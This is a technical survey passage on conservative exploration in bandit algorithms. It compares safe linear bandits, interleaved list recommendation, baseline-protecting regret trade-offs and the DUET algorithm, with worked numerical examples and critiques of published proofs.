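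Choosing actions at random doesn't guarantee that the per-round constraint is met, because the constraint applies to the action actually taken. For example, a company could run an A/B test that shows a new page to a random tenth of its visitors. Before the draw, each visitor's expected reward is at least 90% of the baseline's. But Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2019) note in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* that the visitors who get the new page may have a disastrous experience.

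### From safe steps to better actions

Once the learner has enough data, it can move beyond the neighbourhood of the baseline. It uses the confidence ellipsoid for θ* from the previous section, with estimate θ̂, and treats an action φ as safe if

φ·θ̂ − βw(φ) ≥ (1 − α)b.

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), plays the action that would be best if the estimate were correct. It does so only if that action passes the safety test and the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures information about the least-tested direction, is at least c√t for a chosen constant c. Otherwise it takes a random safe step from the baseline, or from the action with the highest lower bound if that bound is at least as high as the baseline's guaranteed reward.

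The expected regret is at most of order √T·log T. The proof uses the smooth boundary of the ellipsoid of actions, which makes the loss in each round grow roughly with the square of the error in the estimated direction. On a disk of radius 1, with θ* of length 1, an error of 0.1 radians loses only 0.005. The average squared error after t rounds is at most of order (log t)/√t, so the losses over T rounds add up to at most order √T·log T. The algorithm also needs up to order √T exploration rounds. Its basic guarantee bounds the risk of violating the baseline constraint in each round separately. If the risks are chosen to add up to at most δ, the algorithm meets the constraint in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

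Moradipari and colleagues extend the method to any closed, bounded and convex set of actions that contains the unit ball. Their main algorithm, SCLTS, uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random parameter near the estimate and plays the safe action that would be best if that parameter were the true one. A second version, SCLUCB, uses upper confidence bounds. With high probability, the regret is at most of order √T·(log T)^(3/2) for SCLTS and √T·log T for SCLUCB. These bounds match those for the corresponding unconstrained algorithms.

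Both versions keep taking safe steps until the best action is certain to pass the safety test. Let v be the smallest eigenvalue of V and D the greatest length of any action. The best action's lower bound is at most 2βD/√v below its true mean. That mean exceeds the floor by at least Δ_min + αb_min, where Δ_min is again the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline. The best action therefore passes once

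v ≥ [2βD/(Δ_min + αb_min)]².

The required v grows only with log T, so the number of conservative rounds does too, whereas for SEGE it grows with √T. But the bound also grows as 1/α² if the baseline is clearly worse than the best action, and as 1/α⁴ if the learner has to assume that Δ_min is zero. The corresponding rates for CLUCB under the fraction constraint are 1/α and 1/α².

The constants are also large. In the simulation above, Δ_min is 0.14 and β is at least 1, so v has to reach 69. Each safe step adds about 1/450 in the least-tested direction, so the switch would take about 31,000 rounds. Moradipari and colleagues report that the learner earned higher rewards within the first 3,000 rounds, so the simulation apparently used a looser condition than the published one. The looser condition need not have made the learner unsafe, because the requirement on v is there for the regret proof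 and the safety test doesn't depend on it.

If the baseline's reward is unknown, SCLTS2 compares an action's lowest possible reward with (1 − α) times the baseline's highest possible reward. The bound on the number of conservative rounds increases by a factor of up to about (2 − α)², or 3.6 for α = 0.1. Like the test in CLUCB2 of Kazerouni et al., this test uses a different worst-case parameter for each of the two rewards. Bounding the difference between the two sides directly, as Cheng does, should therefore make it less cautious.

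Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB in 250 simulated runs. SEGE stayed above the floor in every round, while CLUCB fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first, as expected from its stricter constraint.

### Replacing part of a list

A service that recommends several items at once can explore without this geometry by putting a few untested items into a list that already works. Katariya and colleagues call this interleaving. They match each item in the new list with one in the default list and require that at most a fraction α of the new items be worse than their matches. With ten films and α = 0.1, at most one film may be worse.

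Their algorithm, iUCB, repeats three steps:

1. It builds a candidate list from the films with the highest upper confidence bounds.
2. It builds a safe list, scoring the default films by their known means and all others by their lower bounds. A new film enters this list only when it is almost certainly at least as good as the one it replaces.
3. Over the next 1/α rounds, it shows the safe list with a different group of candidates swapped in each time. With α = 0.1, it tests all ten candidates in ten rounds.

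Without the second step, nine default films would always stay on the list, and regret would grow in proportion to T unless those films were already among the best.

Every swap must also produce a permitted list. For example, if a list needs one film from each genre, the algorithm can swap films within a genre.

The constraint depends on how many items are worse, not on how much worse they are. Suppose one film on the default list gets a click from 90% of users and the other nine from 10% each, for an average of 1.8 clicks per user. Replacing the popular film with one that nobody wants halves the total, although nine of the ten films are unchanged. Takemura shows that the item constraint does guarantee a fixed share of the default list's reward if every default item is good enough.

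Katariya and colleagues' regret bound is 1/α times the bound for an unconstrained algorithm, because iUCB needs 1/α rounds to test a candidate list that an unconstrained algorithm can test in one. Takemura's worst-case bound has a factor of only √(1/α), ignoring logarithms. If one film in ten can be replaced, so that α = 1/10, the two factors are 10 and about 3.2.

Takemura also lets the available items change between rounds, as they do on a news site. An article may disappear before the learner has tested the rest of the list, so the learner can't spread its tests over ten rounds. His algorithm gives the available places to the items with the widest confidence intervals. The items it leaves out are then no more uncertain than those it tests, which is enough to bound the regret.

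On MovieLens film ratings, iUCB never violated the item constraint in 500,000 rounds. An unconstrained algorithm violated it more than 16,000 times, and 158,000 times when each list needed one film from every genre. Without the genre rule, iUCB's regret was almost twice as high when it could replace only one film at a time as when it could replace five, although its regret bound is about five times as high. These tests treated a user's interest in each film as independent of the rest of the list. Real clicks also depend on a film's position and on what appears beside it, so a good film could look poor in a bad position.

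### Sharing data between agents and tasks

Safe steps yield little information, so learners might benefit from pooling their results. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025) study a network of N agents, each with its own unknown parameter. In each episode, one randomly chosen agent selects an action for all of them to play. They keep playing it while they exchange results with their neighbours, until each has a good estimate of the network's average reward. In a moderately well-connected network of 100 agents, this can take about ten rounds per episode.

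Averaging over N agents reduces the noise by a factor of √N, and the paper claims the same reduction in regret. But the formula for β also contains two terms that do not shrink as N grows. With the paper's experimental settings, those terms add up to 3.48, while the noise term for a single agent is about 0.06, so more agents would barely narrow the confidence region. The measured estimation error fell by a factor of 3.1 between 1 and 10 agents, close to √10, but only halved between 10 and 1,000 agents, when it should have fallen tenfold under √N scaling.

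The multi-agent constraint also provides less of the protection that motivates a per-round rule, because it applies to the average reward over the network. Suppose a standard treatment has a reward of 0.5 at each of two hospitals. A new treatment with a reward of 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other has the same average, so it satisfies the constraint, although patients at the second hospital do far worse.

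*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* keeps a separate constraint for each task. Lin and Moothedath assume that the parameters of all J tasks are combinations of the same r unknown vectors. With 100 tasks, 100 features and r = 2, the learner estimates about 400 numbers instead of 10,000. The learner takes safe steps from each task's baseline for an initial period, estimates the shared vectors from all the data, and then plays the action that looks best for each task.

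Lin and Moothedath give a total regret of order √(rJT), ignoring logarithms, compared with dJ√T for running the method of Moradipari and colleagues separately on each task. The new bound can't hold for arbitrarily many equally large tasks. The learner must still learn r coefficients for each task and loses some reward doing so, so total regret must grow at least in proportion to J. The stated order probably leaves out a factor for the overall size of the parameters, which grows with J.

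The method also assumes that the features of the chosen actions behave like independent Gaussian draws, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive once the learner starts choosing actions by their estimated reward. The method's random steps are Gaussian too, so they have no maximum length and are safe only with high probability. After the initial period, the learner no longer eliminates unsafe actions as SCLTS does, so safety depends on accurate estimates.

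### Useful trials and losses that cannot be averaged

The main objection to the per-round constraint is that it can block trials that would benefit almost everyone. In the example where the alternative earns either 0.4 or 1, trying it once risks losing 0.1, while never trying it may lose 0.5 in every round. Under the fraction constraint, the learner could try the alternative after nine baseline rounds. A hospital that followed the per-round constraint could keep giving thousands of patients an inferior treatment to avoid a small risk to a few.

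With patients, however, the losses and gains fall on different people. Zonlex bears the loss from a bad page and also earns the profit from a better one, so its total reward is a sensible measure. A patient who receives a worse treatment may not benefit from what the doctor learns. Adding up rewards over patients treats the benefit to later patients as compensation for the harm to earlier ones, and a doctor may have no right to make that exchange.

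This is a good reason to limit the loss in each round, but the limit cannot be zero. With α = 0, the safe step has length zero and the learner never leaves the baseline. Takemura proves a similar result for lists, where regret must grow in proportion to T in the worst case if no item may be worse than its partner. Learning under a per-round constraint therefore means accepting a small expected loss for many people. For recommendations, there is some evidence that users prefer this. Katariya and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Schnabel and colleagues, which found it better to mix a little exploration into every list than to show a few purely experimental lists.

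The case is weaker in medicine, where even a small expected loss may include serious harm to some patients. The constraint sets a floor on a treatment's mean reward but doesn't limit how much individual responses vary. But a hospital often has evidence about a new drug before first using it. If earlier trials show that the drug's mean reward is above the floor, the constraint permits the hospital to use it, even if the drug has nothing in common with the standard treatment.

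## Whether the baseline is one action or a spread of actions

Phased Aggression and the other algorithms that keep regret to the baseline below a constant need full information. Under bandit feedback, a learner can keep regret to the baseline below a constant and also have low regret to the best action only if the baseline sometimes plays the other actions.

### The price of favouring a single action

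Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, calculated how much a learner pays for protecting one action when rewards are stochastic. Let B be the largest expected regret to the baseline that an algorithm can have over T rounds, whatever the actions' means. Its worst-case regret to at least one of the K alternatives is then at least of order

KT/B.

For T = 10,000 and four alternatives, the best possible combinations are as follows, ignoring constant factors.

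| Worst-case regret to the baseline | Worst-case regret to each alternative |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 400 |
| 20 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 |

The top row shows what an ordinary algorithm achieves. In the bottom row, the regret to an alternative can be as large as T, so the learner may do no better than if it had never tried the alternatives. By contrast, Koolen calculated that protecting the baseline adds fairly little regret under full information.

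The learner can also favour some alternatives over others. Let B(a) be the worst-case regret to action a. A set of these regrets is achievable, up to constants, if each action's regret is at least the smaller of T and the sum of T/B(a) over the other actions a. With a baseline regret of 20, the four alternatives could have regrets of about 1,040, 2,080, 3,130 and 4,170 instead of 2,000 each, which lowers the regret to one alternative and raises it for the other three.

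The trade-off arises because testing an alternative can lose reward. Suppose an alternative is either better or worse than the baseline by ε. The learner needs about 1/ε² trials to find out which, and those trials lose about 1/ε in total if the alternative is worse. A learner allowed to lose only B can therefore run the test only if ε is at least about 1/B. If the alternative is better by slightly less than 1/B, the learner doesn't find this out and misses out on about T/B in reward over the run. With K alternatives to test separately, the learner can lose only about B/K on each, so the reward it could miss rises to about KT/B.

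Lattimore's proof makes this precise by comparing two problems that differ only in the mean of one alternative. The baseline is the best action in one problem, and the alternative is the best in the other. A learner that meets its regret targets in both must play the best action in at least three quarters of the rounds of each. Only the alternative's rewards differ between the problems, so the learner must try the alternative often enough to tell them apart. An inequality from information theory shows that this takes at least 1/(4ε²) trials. The published proof has 1/(2ε²) because it leaves out a square, so the constant of 8 in the theorem should be 16, but the order of the bound is the same.

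The argument depends on noise, since a single trial would reveal an action's mean if rewards didn't vary. It still applies when no particular action is favoured. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a trade-off of the same form between a learner's worst-case regret on a favourable class of problems and its worst-case regret on all problems. The product of the two regrets must be at least of order T times the number of actions, unless the regret on all problems grows in proportion to T.

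### Unbalanced MOSS

Lattimore's algorithm reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It modifies MOSS, a version of UCB whose worst-case regret is of order √(KT), without UCB's logarithm. Unbalanced MOSS takes a regret target B(a) for each action and always plays the action with the highest value of

(average reward) + √[(4/n)·ln(T²/(B(a)²n))] − B(a)/T,

where n is the number of times the learner has played the action. If the logarithm is negative, the algorithm replaces it with zero.

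Suppose T = 10,000, the baseline's target is 20 and each alternative's target is 2,000. For an alternative, T²/B(a)² is 25, so its square-root bonus falls to zero after 25 plays and its score becomes its average reward minus 0.2. The baseline's score is its average reward minus only 0.002, plus a bonus that stays positive throughout the run. The learner therefore returns to the alternative only if its average is about 0.2 or more above the baseline's. An alternative whose true mean is 0.19 higher than the baseline's may go unused, which would lose up to 1,900 in total reward, just within the alternative's target of 2,000.

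Lattimore proves that the regret to each action is at most 252 times its target. The constant is too large for the bound to be useful in this example, but the theorem shows that no other algorithm can improve on the trade-off by more than a constant factor. In a simulation with ten actions, Unbalanced MOSS did better than MOSS when the best action was one of the two most favoured, and worse when it was any of the other eight.

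For adversarial rewards, Lattimore gives the baseline a larger starting weight, as Hutter and Poland did under full information. The regret to an action with starting weight w is at most about

ηKT + ln(1/w)/η,

where η is the learning rate. To keep the regret to the baseline below B, the first term must be small, so η can be at most of order B/(KT). The second term is then of order (KT/B)·ln(1/w) for the alternatives. Unequal weights cost far more here than under full information, because the learner has to estimate the rewards it doesn't see, and the errors in those estimates force it to learn slowly. The resulting bound is larger than the stochastic one by a logarithm, and Lattimore leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

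### A baseline that tries every action

Müller and colleagues avoid the trade-off by changing the baseline to a random mixture that selects every action with probability at least κ, called the mixture's coverage. Whenever the learner plays this mixture, it collects data on the alternatives without falling behind the baseline on average.

The learner still sees only one result per round, so it uses importance weighting to estimate the others. Müller and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1. After each round, the learner divides the observed cost by the probability with which it chose that action, and sets its estimate for every other action to zero. If an action costs 0.5 and the learner chooses it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 5 when the action is chosen and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.5.

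These estimates are correct on average but can be extremely large. Suppose the baseline is a single action and the learner follows Hedge with probability 1/64. If Hedge gives an alternative a probability of 0.01, the learner plays it with probability 1/6,400, and a loss of 1 then produces an estimate of 6,400. One such estimate could mislead the learner about which action is best. If the baseline has coverage κ and the learner follows it at least half the time, the learner plays every action with probability at least κ/2, so no estimate can exceed 2/κ.

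The rest of the algorithm is Phased Aggression with estimated costs. For K actions in total, the regret bound R, which sets the starting probability of 1/R and the lead of 2R that ends a phase, should be

(2/κ)·√(2T·ln K).

Müller and colleagues use half this value, but their lemma gives the full value. With the full value, Hedge's estimated regret stays below R as long as its weight is at most 1/2, so the doubling argument for Phased Aggression bounds the total estimated shortfall by 1. Since the estimates are correct on average, expected baseline regret is also at most 1.

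In the last phase, the learner follows Hedge alone, so coverage no longer limits the estimates. But the learner has no more tests to run, and the usual bound on Hedge's expected regret is enough for the proof. Overall, regret to the best action is of order √T/κ, up to logarithmic factors. Müller and colleagues report that Phased Aggression was the only full-information algorithm they could adapt to bandit feedback in this way while keeping regret of order √T.

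### Games where the baseline is an equilibrium

Müller and colleagues developed the method for repeated two-player games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each action with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. This equilibrium strategy is a natural baseline with κ = 1/3, but it still only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. An ordinary learning algorithm would soon learn to play paper against that opponent, but it could lose on the order of √T to a skilled one.

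When the baseline is the equilibrium, the learner's expected loss never exceeds a constant, which is 1 on the cost scale, or 2 points if a win earns one point and a defeat loses one. Against an opponent who plays a fixed strategy with a weakness, the learner's winnings eventually grow in proportion to T.

The learner can take a very long time to reach the last phase. For T = 10,000, R is 889, or 1,024 after rounding up to a power of two. If the opponent always plays rock, paper's lead over the equilibrium grows by half a unit of loss per round, so each phase lasts about 4,096 rounds. The learner ends the run in its third phase, still playing the equilibrium in 255 of every 256 rounds. It wins at most about 20 of a possible 10,000 points. With T = 100,000,000, it reaches the last phase after about 9% of the run.

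The opponent may also adapt. The guarantee compares the learner with the best fixed strategy against the moves the opponent actually made. If the opponent returns to the equilibrium as soon as the learner starts to exploit a weakness, the learner can win little, even if its regret is low.

Many equilibria never use some actions, which makes κ zero. Running the algorithm only on the actions that the equilibrium uses avoids this. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, this raises κ from zero to 1/3. The limit on losses still holds, but the learner is now compared only with the best strategy limited to those actions.

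Restricting a learner to the equilibrium's actions can lose it many points. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth half a point, and a fourth action wins a full point against rock but loses a full point to paper and to scissors. Mixing rock, paper and scissors equally is still an equilibrium, and the fourth action loses a third of a point per round against it. But against an opponent who always plays rock, the fourth action scores 1 per round and paper only 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner restricted to the equilibrium's actions would score at least 5,000 points less than one that always played the fourth action.

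Müller and colleagues extend the algorithm to games with several moves, where κ is the smallest probability the baseline assigns to any complete sequence of the player's own moves. Each sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so a further difficulty is that κ shrinks as games get longer. If the player makes ten decisions between two options each, κ can be at most 1/1,024, even when the baseline gives both options equal probability every time.

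### How much coverage is worth

Low coverage makes learning slow for any algorithm. Müller and colleagues prove that if baseline regret stays below a constant, the regret to the best action must be at least of order

√(T/κ)

in the worst case, minus a term that matters only when κT is small. Suppose there are two actions, T = 10,000, and the baseline plays the second action with probability κ = 0.01. It plays that action about 100 times, and if the action is worse, the learner can't play it much more often without falling behind. A hundred trials can detect a difference of about 0.1. If the second action is in fact better by that amount, the learner may miss it and lose about 1,000, which equals √(T/κ).

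This calculation also shows why an owner can't avoid Lattimore's result by adding a little randomness to a single-action baseline. If the baseline plays each of K alternatives with probability κ, it can lose κKT over the run. Keeping that loss constant requires κ of order 1/T, which makes √(T/κ) of order T.

If a baseline already has coverage, its earnings already include the loss from this exploration. Suppose Zonlex's old page earns 0.5 per round, a new page earns 0.1, and the company already shows the new page to a tenth of its visitors. This mixture earns 0.46 per round, so a learner whose total stays within 1 of the mixture's can still finish about 400 behind the old page after 10,000 rounds. The guarantee is valuable if the company was going to keep the mixture anyway, but it doesn't protect the income from the old page. An equilibrium has no such loss against an opponent who also plays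 the equilibrium, because all the actions it uses then earn the same.

Coverage also requires a finite set of actions, because a baseline can't give each of infinitely many actions, such as prices, a probability of at least κ. Results for infinite action sets therefore need other assumptions, such as smooth rewards or policies.

### Covering components instead of whole actions

Even a finite set may have far too many actions for a baseline to cover. Suppose a delivery company chooses a route through ten districts in a row, with two possible roads through each. There are 1,024 routes, so a baseline that covers all of them has κ of at most 1/1,024. But there are only 20 roads, and a driver who records the time spent on each road taken learns about every route that uses any of those roads.

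*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, an October 2026 preprint by Hu and colleagues, uses this kind of feedback. Each action is a set of components whose costs add up, and the learner sees the cost of each component it selects. The paper's algorithm, DUET (Doubling Under Empirical Tests), requires the baseline to select each component with probability at least κ. The delivery company could use two routes equally often, one that takes the left road in every district and one that takes the right road in every district. The baseline then has κ = 1/2, although it never uses the other 1,022 routes. A smaller example has three components and a baseline that plays {1, 2} and {2, 3} equally often. The baseline never plays {1, 3}, but the learner can still estimate that action's cost from the costs of components 1 and 3.

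DUET also removes the need to know T. It works much like COMPASS-Hedge, which Hu and colleagues note needs no coverage because it has full information. Both give weight w to a learning algorithm and the rest to the baseline. Both double a threshold R when the learning algorithm's regret exceeds it, and otherwise raise w when the baseline falls far enough behind the best action. DUET applies both tests to estimated losses, and it doubles w only when the baseline is more than 4R behind, rather than 2R as in COMPASS-Hedge. R starts at 2L, where L is an upper bound on any action's loss in a round, and w starts at 1/2. Whenever R doubles, w drops to L/R.

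Unlike the algorithm of Müller and colleagues, DUET can return to the baseline after abandoning it, because the regret test continues when w is 1.

The threshold of 4R in the baseline test gives DUET a smaller bound on baseline regret than COMPASS-Hedge. When that test ends a phase, the baseline is more than 4R behind the best action, while the learning algorithm is at most R behind it. The learner has therefore gained more than 3wR on the baseline, according to the estimates. In the last phase before R changes, it can lose at most 2wR, because a single round can push the regret past R by no more than R. Since wR takes the values L, 2L, 4L and so on, the total loss up to the end of phase k is at most

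2·2^(k−1)·L − 3·(2^(k−1) − 1)·L = 3L − 2^(k−1)·L,

which is never more than 2L. R doubles at most about log T times, so baseline regret is of order log T, compared with log² T for COMPASS-Hedge.

### DUET's three guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove three bounds on expected regret for every fixed horizon. Let m be the largest number of components in an action, N the number of actions, and

J = 3 + log₂(2mT/(Lκ)),

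with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number.

- Baseline regret is at most 2LJ, whatever the source of the costs.
- For adversarial costs, regret to the best action is of order mJ³·√(T·ln(eN)/κ) + LJ².
- For stochastic costs with a single best action, it is of order (m²/(κΔ))·J³·ln(eNT) + LJ², where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions.

The baseline bound is useful at ordinary horizons, but the adversarial bound is not. In rock-paper-scissors with T = 10,000, J is 19 and the baseline bound is 38, compared with 1 for Müller and colleagues' algorithm and about 100 for an ordinary one, ignoring constants. The adversarial bound includes the factor J³, which is already 6,859 at this horizon. Even if the hidden constant were 1, this bound would exceed T for every run of up to ten billion rounds.

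Most of the proof deals with the timing of restarts. An ordinary regret bound applies to a number of rounds fixed in advance, but DUET ends a phase when its estimates cross a threshold. A run of lucky estimates can make a poor action look best and end the phase at the same moment. Hu and colleagues therefore bound the expected regret relative to whichever action looks best when the phase ends. While DUET still plays the baseline part of the time, coverage limits the errors in the estimates. Once w reaches 1, coverage no longer limits them, so DUET switches to a different learning algorithm. The upper bound on this second algorithm's regret never decreases during the phase, so the bound at a fixed later round also holds for any earlier stopping point.

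DUET's main practical limitation is computation, because it updates a weight for every action whenever it mixes with the baseline. These updates are easy with 1,024 routes, but a journey through 30 districts would have more than a billion routes.

Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have these guarantees in general without coverage. In their example, there are two actions and the baseline always plays the same one. If the learner's regret to the baseline never exceeds B, where 1 ≤ B < √T/30, then its regret to the other action is at least T/(330B) on some stochastic problem. With B of order log T, this bound is of order T/log T, so allowing logarithmic instead of constant baseline regret barely helps. Lattimore's trade-off gives the same order for one alternative.

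### The remaining gap

For adversarial costs, Müller and colleagues' upper bound of √T/κ is 1/√κ times their lower bound of √(T/κ). That factor is 1.7 in rock-paper-scissors and 10 when κ = 0.01. With κ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the upper bound equals T and the lower bound is 1,000.

The extra factor comes from choosing R in advance. R has to exceed Hedge's estimated regret in every possible run, including one in which the estimates reach 2/κ in every round. Estimates that large are rare. If the learner plays an action with probability κ/2, the square of that action's estimate can reach 4/κ² but averages at most 2/κ. DUET raises R only when the observed regret requires it, so its analysis can use the average, and its regret grows as √(T/κ).

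For stochastic costs, Müller and colleagues reach regret of order √(T/κ) with a separate algorithm. It starts with the baseline's probabilities and keeps a confidence interval for each action's mean reward. Whenever one action's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, the algorithm moves the worse action's probability to the action with the highest lower bound. If the intervals are correct, each move increases the expected reward, so it never drops below the baseline's. The best action never loses probability, so the learner keeps playing it with probability at least κ and its interval keeps narrowing. The regret bound also has a term of order 1/κ², ignoring a logarithmic factor, and this term is larger than √(T/κ) until T reaches about 1/κ³, which is a million rounds when κ = 0.01.

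The table gives the bounds for single-component actions, leaving out logarithms in the last column.

| Result | Costs | Baseline regret | Regret to the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, main algorithm | Adversarial | At most 1 | √T/κ |
| Müller and colleagues, separate algorithm | Stochastic | At most 1 | √(T/κ) + 1/κ² |
| DUET | Adversarial | Order log T | √(T/κ) |
| Lower bound | Either | Constant | At least √(T/κ) |

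The lower bound's proof also holds when baseline regret may grow as log T, provided that κT is much larger than log² T. DUET's dependence on κ is therefore the best possible up to logarithms, although Hu and colleagues list improving it as future work. The J⁶ inside the square root of DUET's bound leaves far more room for improvement. Neither paper shows whether an algorithm can keep baseline regret constant against an adversary and also achieve regret of order √(T/κ) to the best action.

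## How much regret the constraint must add

Up to logarithmic factors, Conservative UCB has worst-case regret of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) under the fraction constraint. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

### The smallest possible penalty

The lower bound applies to any algorithm whose expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀T, whatever the alternatives' means. For some choice of those means, its expected regret is at least

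max{K/(51.5·αμ₀), √(KT)/7.2}.

The theorem holds when μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1. The first term comes from the constraint, and the second from the ordinary difficulty of learning.

Lattimore's trade-off implies the first term, up to a constant. If regret to the baseline never exceeds B, the worst-case regret to some alternative is at least of order KT/B. The constraint permits a shortfall of B = αμ₀T, so T cancels and the bound is of order K/(αμ₀). Lattimore assumed that the learner doesn't know μ₀. Wu and colleagues show that knowing it lowers the bound by at most a constant factor.

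For example, suppose K = 4, T = 10,000, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, so the learner may lose at most 5 in total. It needs at least 1/(4 × 0.2²) = 6.25 trials of an action to tell whether that action is 0.2 worse than the baseline or 0.2 better. Testing four poor alternatives therefore takes 25 trials and loses 5, which uses up the allowance. If the gaps are any smaller, the learner can't finish all the tests within the allowance and may miss an action that would have earned almost 2,000 more, which is about K/(4αμ₀). The theorem guarantees a regret of only 155 here because its proof loses a constant factor.

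With K = 4, T = 10,000 and μ₀ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, the constraint's term is 8/α and the learning term is 200, so the constraint's term is larger when α is below 0.04. With the theorem's constants, that threshold is about 0.006. At α = 0.1 the constraint's term is 80, so a company that can give up a tenth of its revenue loses more from learning than from the constraint.

The penalty is about as large as the regret that UCB incurs while the constraint could still restrict it. The allowance αμ₀t overtakes UCB's regret after about K/(αμ₀)² rounds, or 1,600 with α = 0.1. By then that regret is √(K·K/(αμ₀)²) = K/(αμ₀), which is about the size of the penalty.

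The same calculation shows when less frequent checks help. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* proves that regret approaches that of an unconstrained learner as the checks become rarer. With α = 0.1, checks spaced 1,600 rounds apart would hardly restrict UCB. With α = 0.01, they would have to be 160,000 rounds apart for the same effect, so even a single check at the end of a 10,000-round run would restrict UCB.

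### Whether the penalty grows with time

The lower bound's first term does not depend on T, but the matching term in Wu and colleagues' upper bound, KL/(αμ₀), grows with log T through L. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni and colleagues present CLUCB's constant penalty as an improvement on this. The improvement is in the proof, because Conservative UCB also has a constant penalty if the failure probability δ is fixed.

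To bound the number of baseline rounds, Wu and colleagues calculate the most budget each alternative could have used and add up these amounts. The best action earns a surplus that grows with every trial. They use part of that surplus to offset uncertainty about the best action and discard the rest, which could have covered losses from the other actions.

Suppose instead that the proof treats all the trials together. Let N₀ be the number of baseline rounds before the last one, and s the number of trials of alternatives by then. The best action exceeds the constraint's requirement by m − (1 − α)μ₀ = Δ₀ + αμ₀ per round. If the confidence intervals are correct, the failed budget test implies

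αμ₀N₀ < K + 1 + 4√(K·ψ(s)·s) − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)s.

Half of the square-root term bounds the regret from the trials, and the other half allows for the learner's uncertainty about their means. Since ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ) grows very slowly, the last term eventually outweighs the square root. The right side therefore has a maximum that does not depend on T, and N₀ is at most of order

K·ln(K/[δ(Δ₀ + αμ₀)])/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)].

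With K = 4, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1, Δ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the full inequality limits the number of baseline rounds to about 166,000, however long the run. This bound is uninformative for a run of 10,000 rounds, which cannot contain more than 10,000 baseline rounds.

Fixing δ is a problem if the goal is low expected regret, because runs in which the intervals fail can add as much as δT to it. With δ = 0.01, that is 100 for T = 10,000 and 10,000 for T = 1,000,000. The usual remedy is to set δ = 1/T, which puts log T back into ψ. CLUCB's bound contains the square of ln(1/√δ), so it then grows with (ln T)². For Conservative UCB in the example above, the limit on baseline rounds rises from about 208,000 when T is a million to 270,000 when T is a trillion.

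Some logarithmic growth in regret is unavoidable if the constraint applies to mean rewards and must hold with probability 1 − 1/T. Suppose the baseline earns a known 0.5, α = 0.1, and the only alternative has a mean of either 0 or 0.6, with normal noise of variance 1. If the mean is 0, the learner may try the alternative once for every nine baseline rounds, and it may exceed that rate with probability at most 1/T. If the mean is 0.6, the learner has to exceed that rate in most runs, or its regret will grow in proportion to T. It therefore needs enough trials to be almost certain that the mean is not 0.

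The information inequality that Wu and colleagues use for their lower bound implies an average of at least ln(1/(4δ))/0.36 trials. For δ = 1/10,000, this is about 22 trials, which require at least 186 baseline rounds. Conservative UCB needed about 1,930 baseline rounds in the earlier calculation for the same problem, or 535 with narrower intervals. With δ = 1/T, the minimum number of baseline rounds grows as 25 ln T.

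A constraint on received rewards avoids this requirement, so GenCB, the algorithm of Du and colleagues, can have an expected penalty that does not depend on T. Their proof has a gap because it applies a bound on luck at a fixed round to the last baseline round, which itself depends on luck. A bound that holds in all rounds at once should close the gap, since long misleading runs of data are very unlikely.

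GenCB also satisfies the constraint in expectation, because if the total reward is at least (1 − α)μ₀t in every run, so is its average over runs. An owner who needs only the expectation guarantee can therefore avoid the logarithm, as long as the baseline's reward is fixed and rewards are never negative.

### The baseline's gap and the number of features

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that shows how the penalty changes when the baseline is nearly optimal, which the worst-case bound K/(αμ₀) does not. They use a general method that turns a lower bound for ordinary learning into one for learning under the fraction constraint.

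Take any conservative algorithm and remove its baseline rounds. What remains is an ordinary learning algorithm, so on some problem its regret after s trials is at least ξ√s, where ξ is of order √K for separate actions. The trials then fall short of the constraint's requirement by at least

ξ√s − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)s.

The largest value of this expression is ξ²/[4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)], and the baseline rounds have to cover it at αμ₀ each. Each baseline round also adds Δ₀ to the regret. The penalty is therefore at least of order

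ξ²Δ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)].

A learner could avoid this shortfall by making too few trials to reach the maximum, but it would then play the baseline for nearly the whole run, and its regret would grow in proportion to T.

The upper and lower bounds match because the same expression limits the reserve for an improved BudgetFirst. For separate actions, ξ² is of order K. For linear rewards with d features, unconstrained regret is of order d√T, so ξ² is of order d². This gives Yang and colleagues the first lower bound for the linear problem, which shows that CLUCB's penalty has the right order when the baseline's reward and gap are fixed.

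The new bound is consistent with the older one, even though its factor Δ₀/(Δ₀ + αμ₀) is always below 1 and makes the penalty smaller than K/(αμ₀). Yang and colleagues explain that the older bound requires this factor to be at least 0.9. Wu and colleagues do not list this condition, but their proof implies it, because whenever the constraint's term dominates, the proof uses problems in which the baseline's gap is more than 12 times αμ₀. In the example with α = 0.001, the gap is 0.2 and αμ₀ is 0.0005, so the two bounds are almost equal.

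CLUCB2 of Garcelon et al. changes how a linear learner estimates its budget. Instead of applying CLUCB's confidence ellipsoid to the s past plays, it adds up the rewards they have yielded and subtracts a margin for luck,

σ√(2sℓ) + 2ℓ/3, where ℓ = ln(3s²/δ).

The learner uses the ellipsoid only for the action it is about to play. Its margin for the total reward earned so far does not depend on the number of features, d, because it can estimate this total without knowing which features contributed to it. The ellipsoid's margin for the same total is larger by a factor of about √d.

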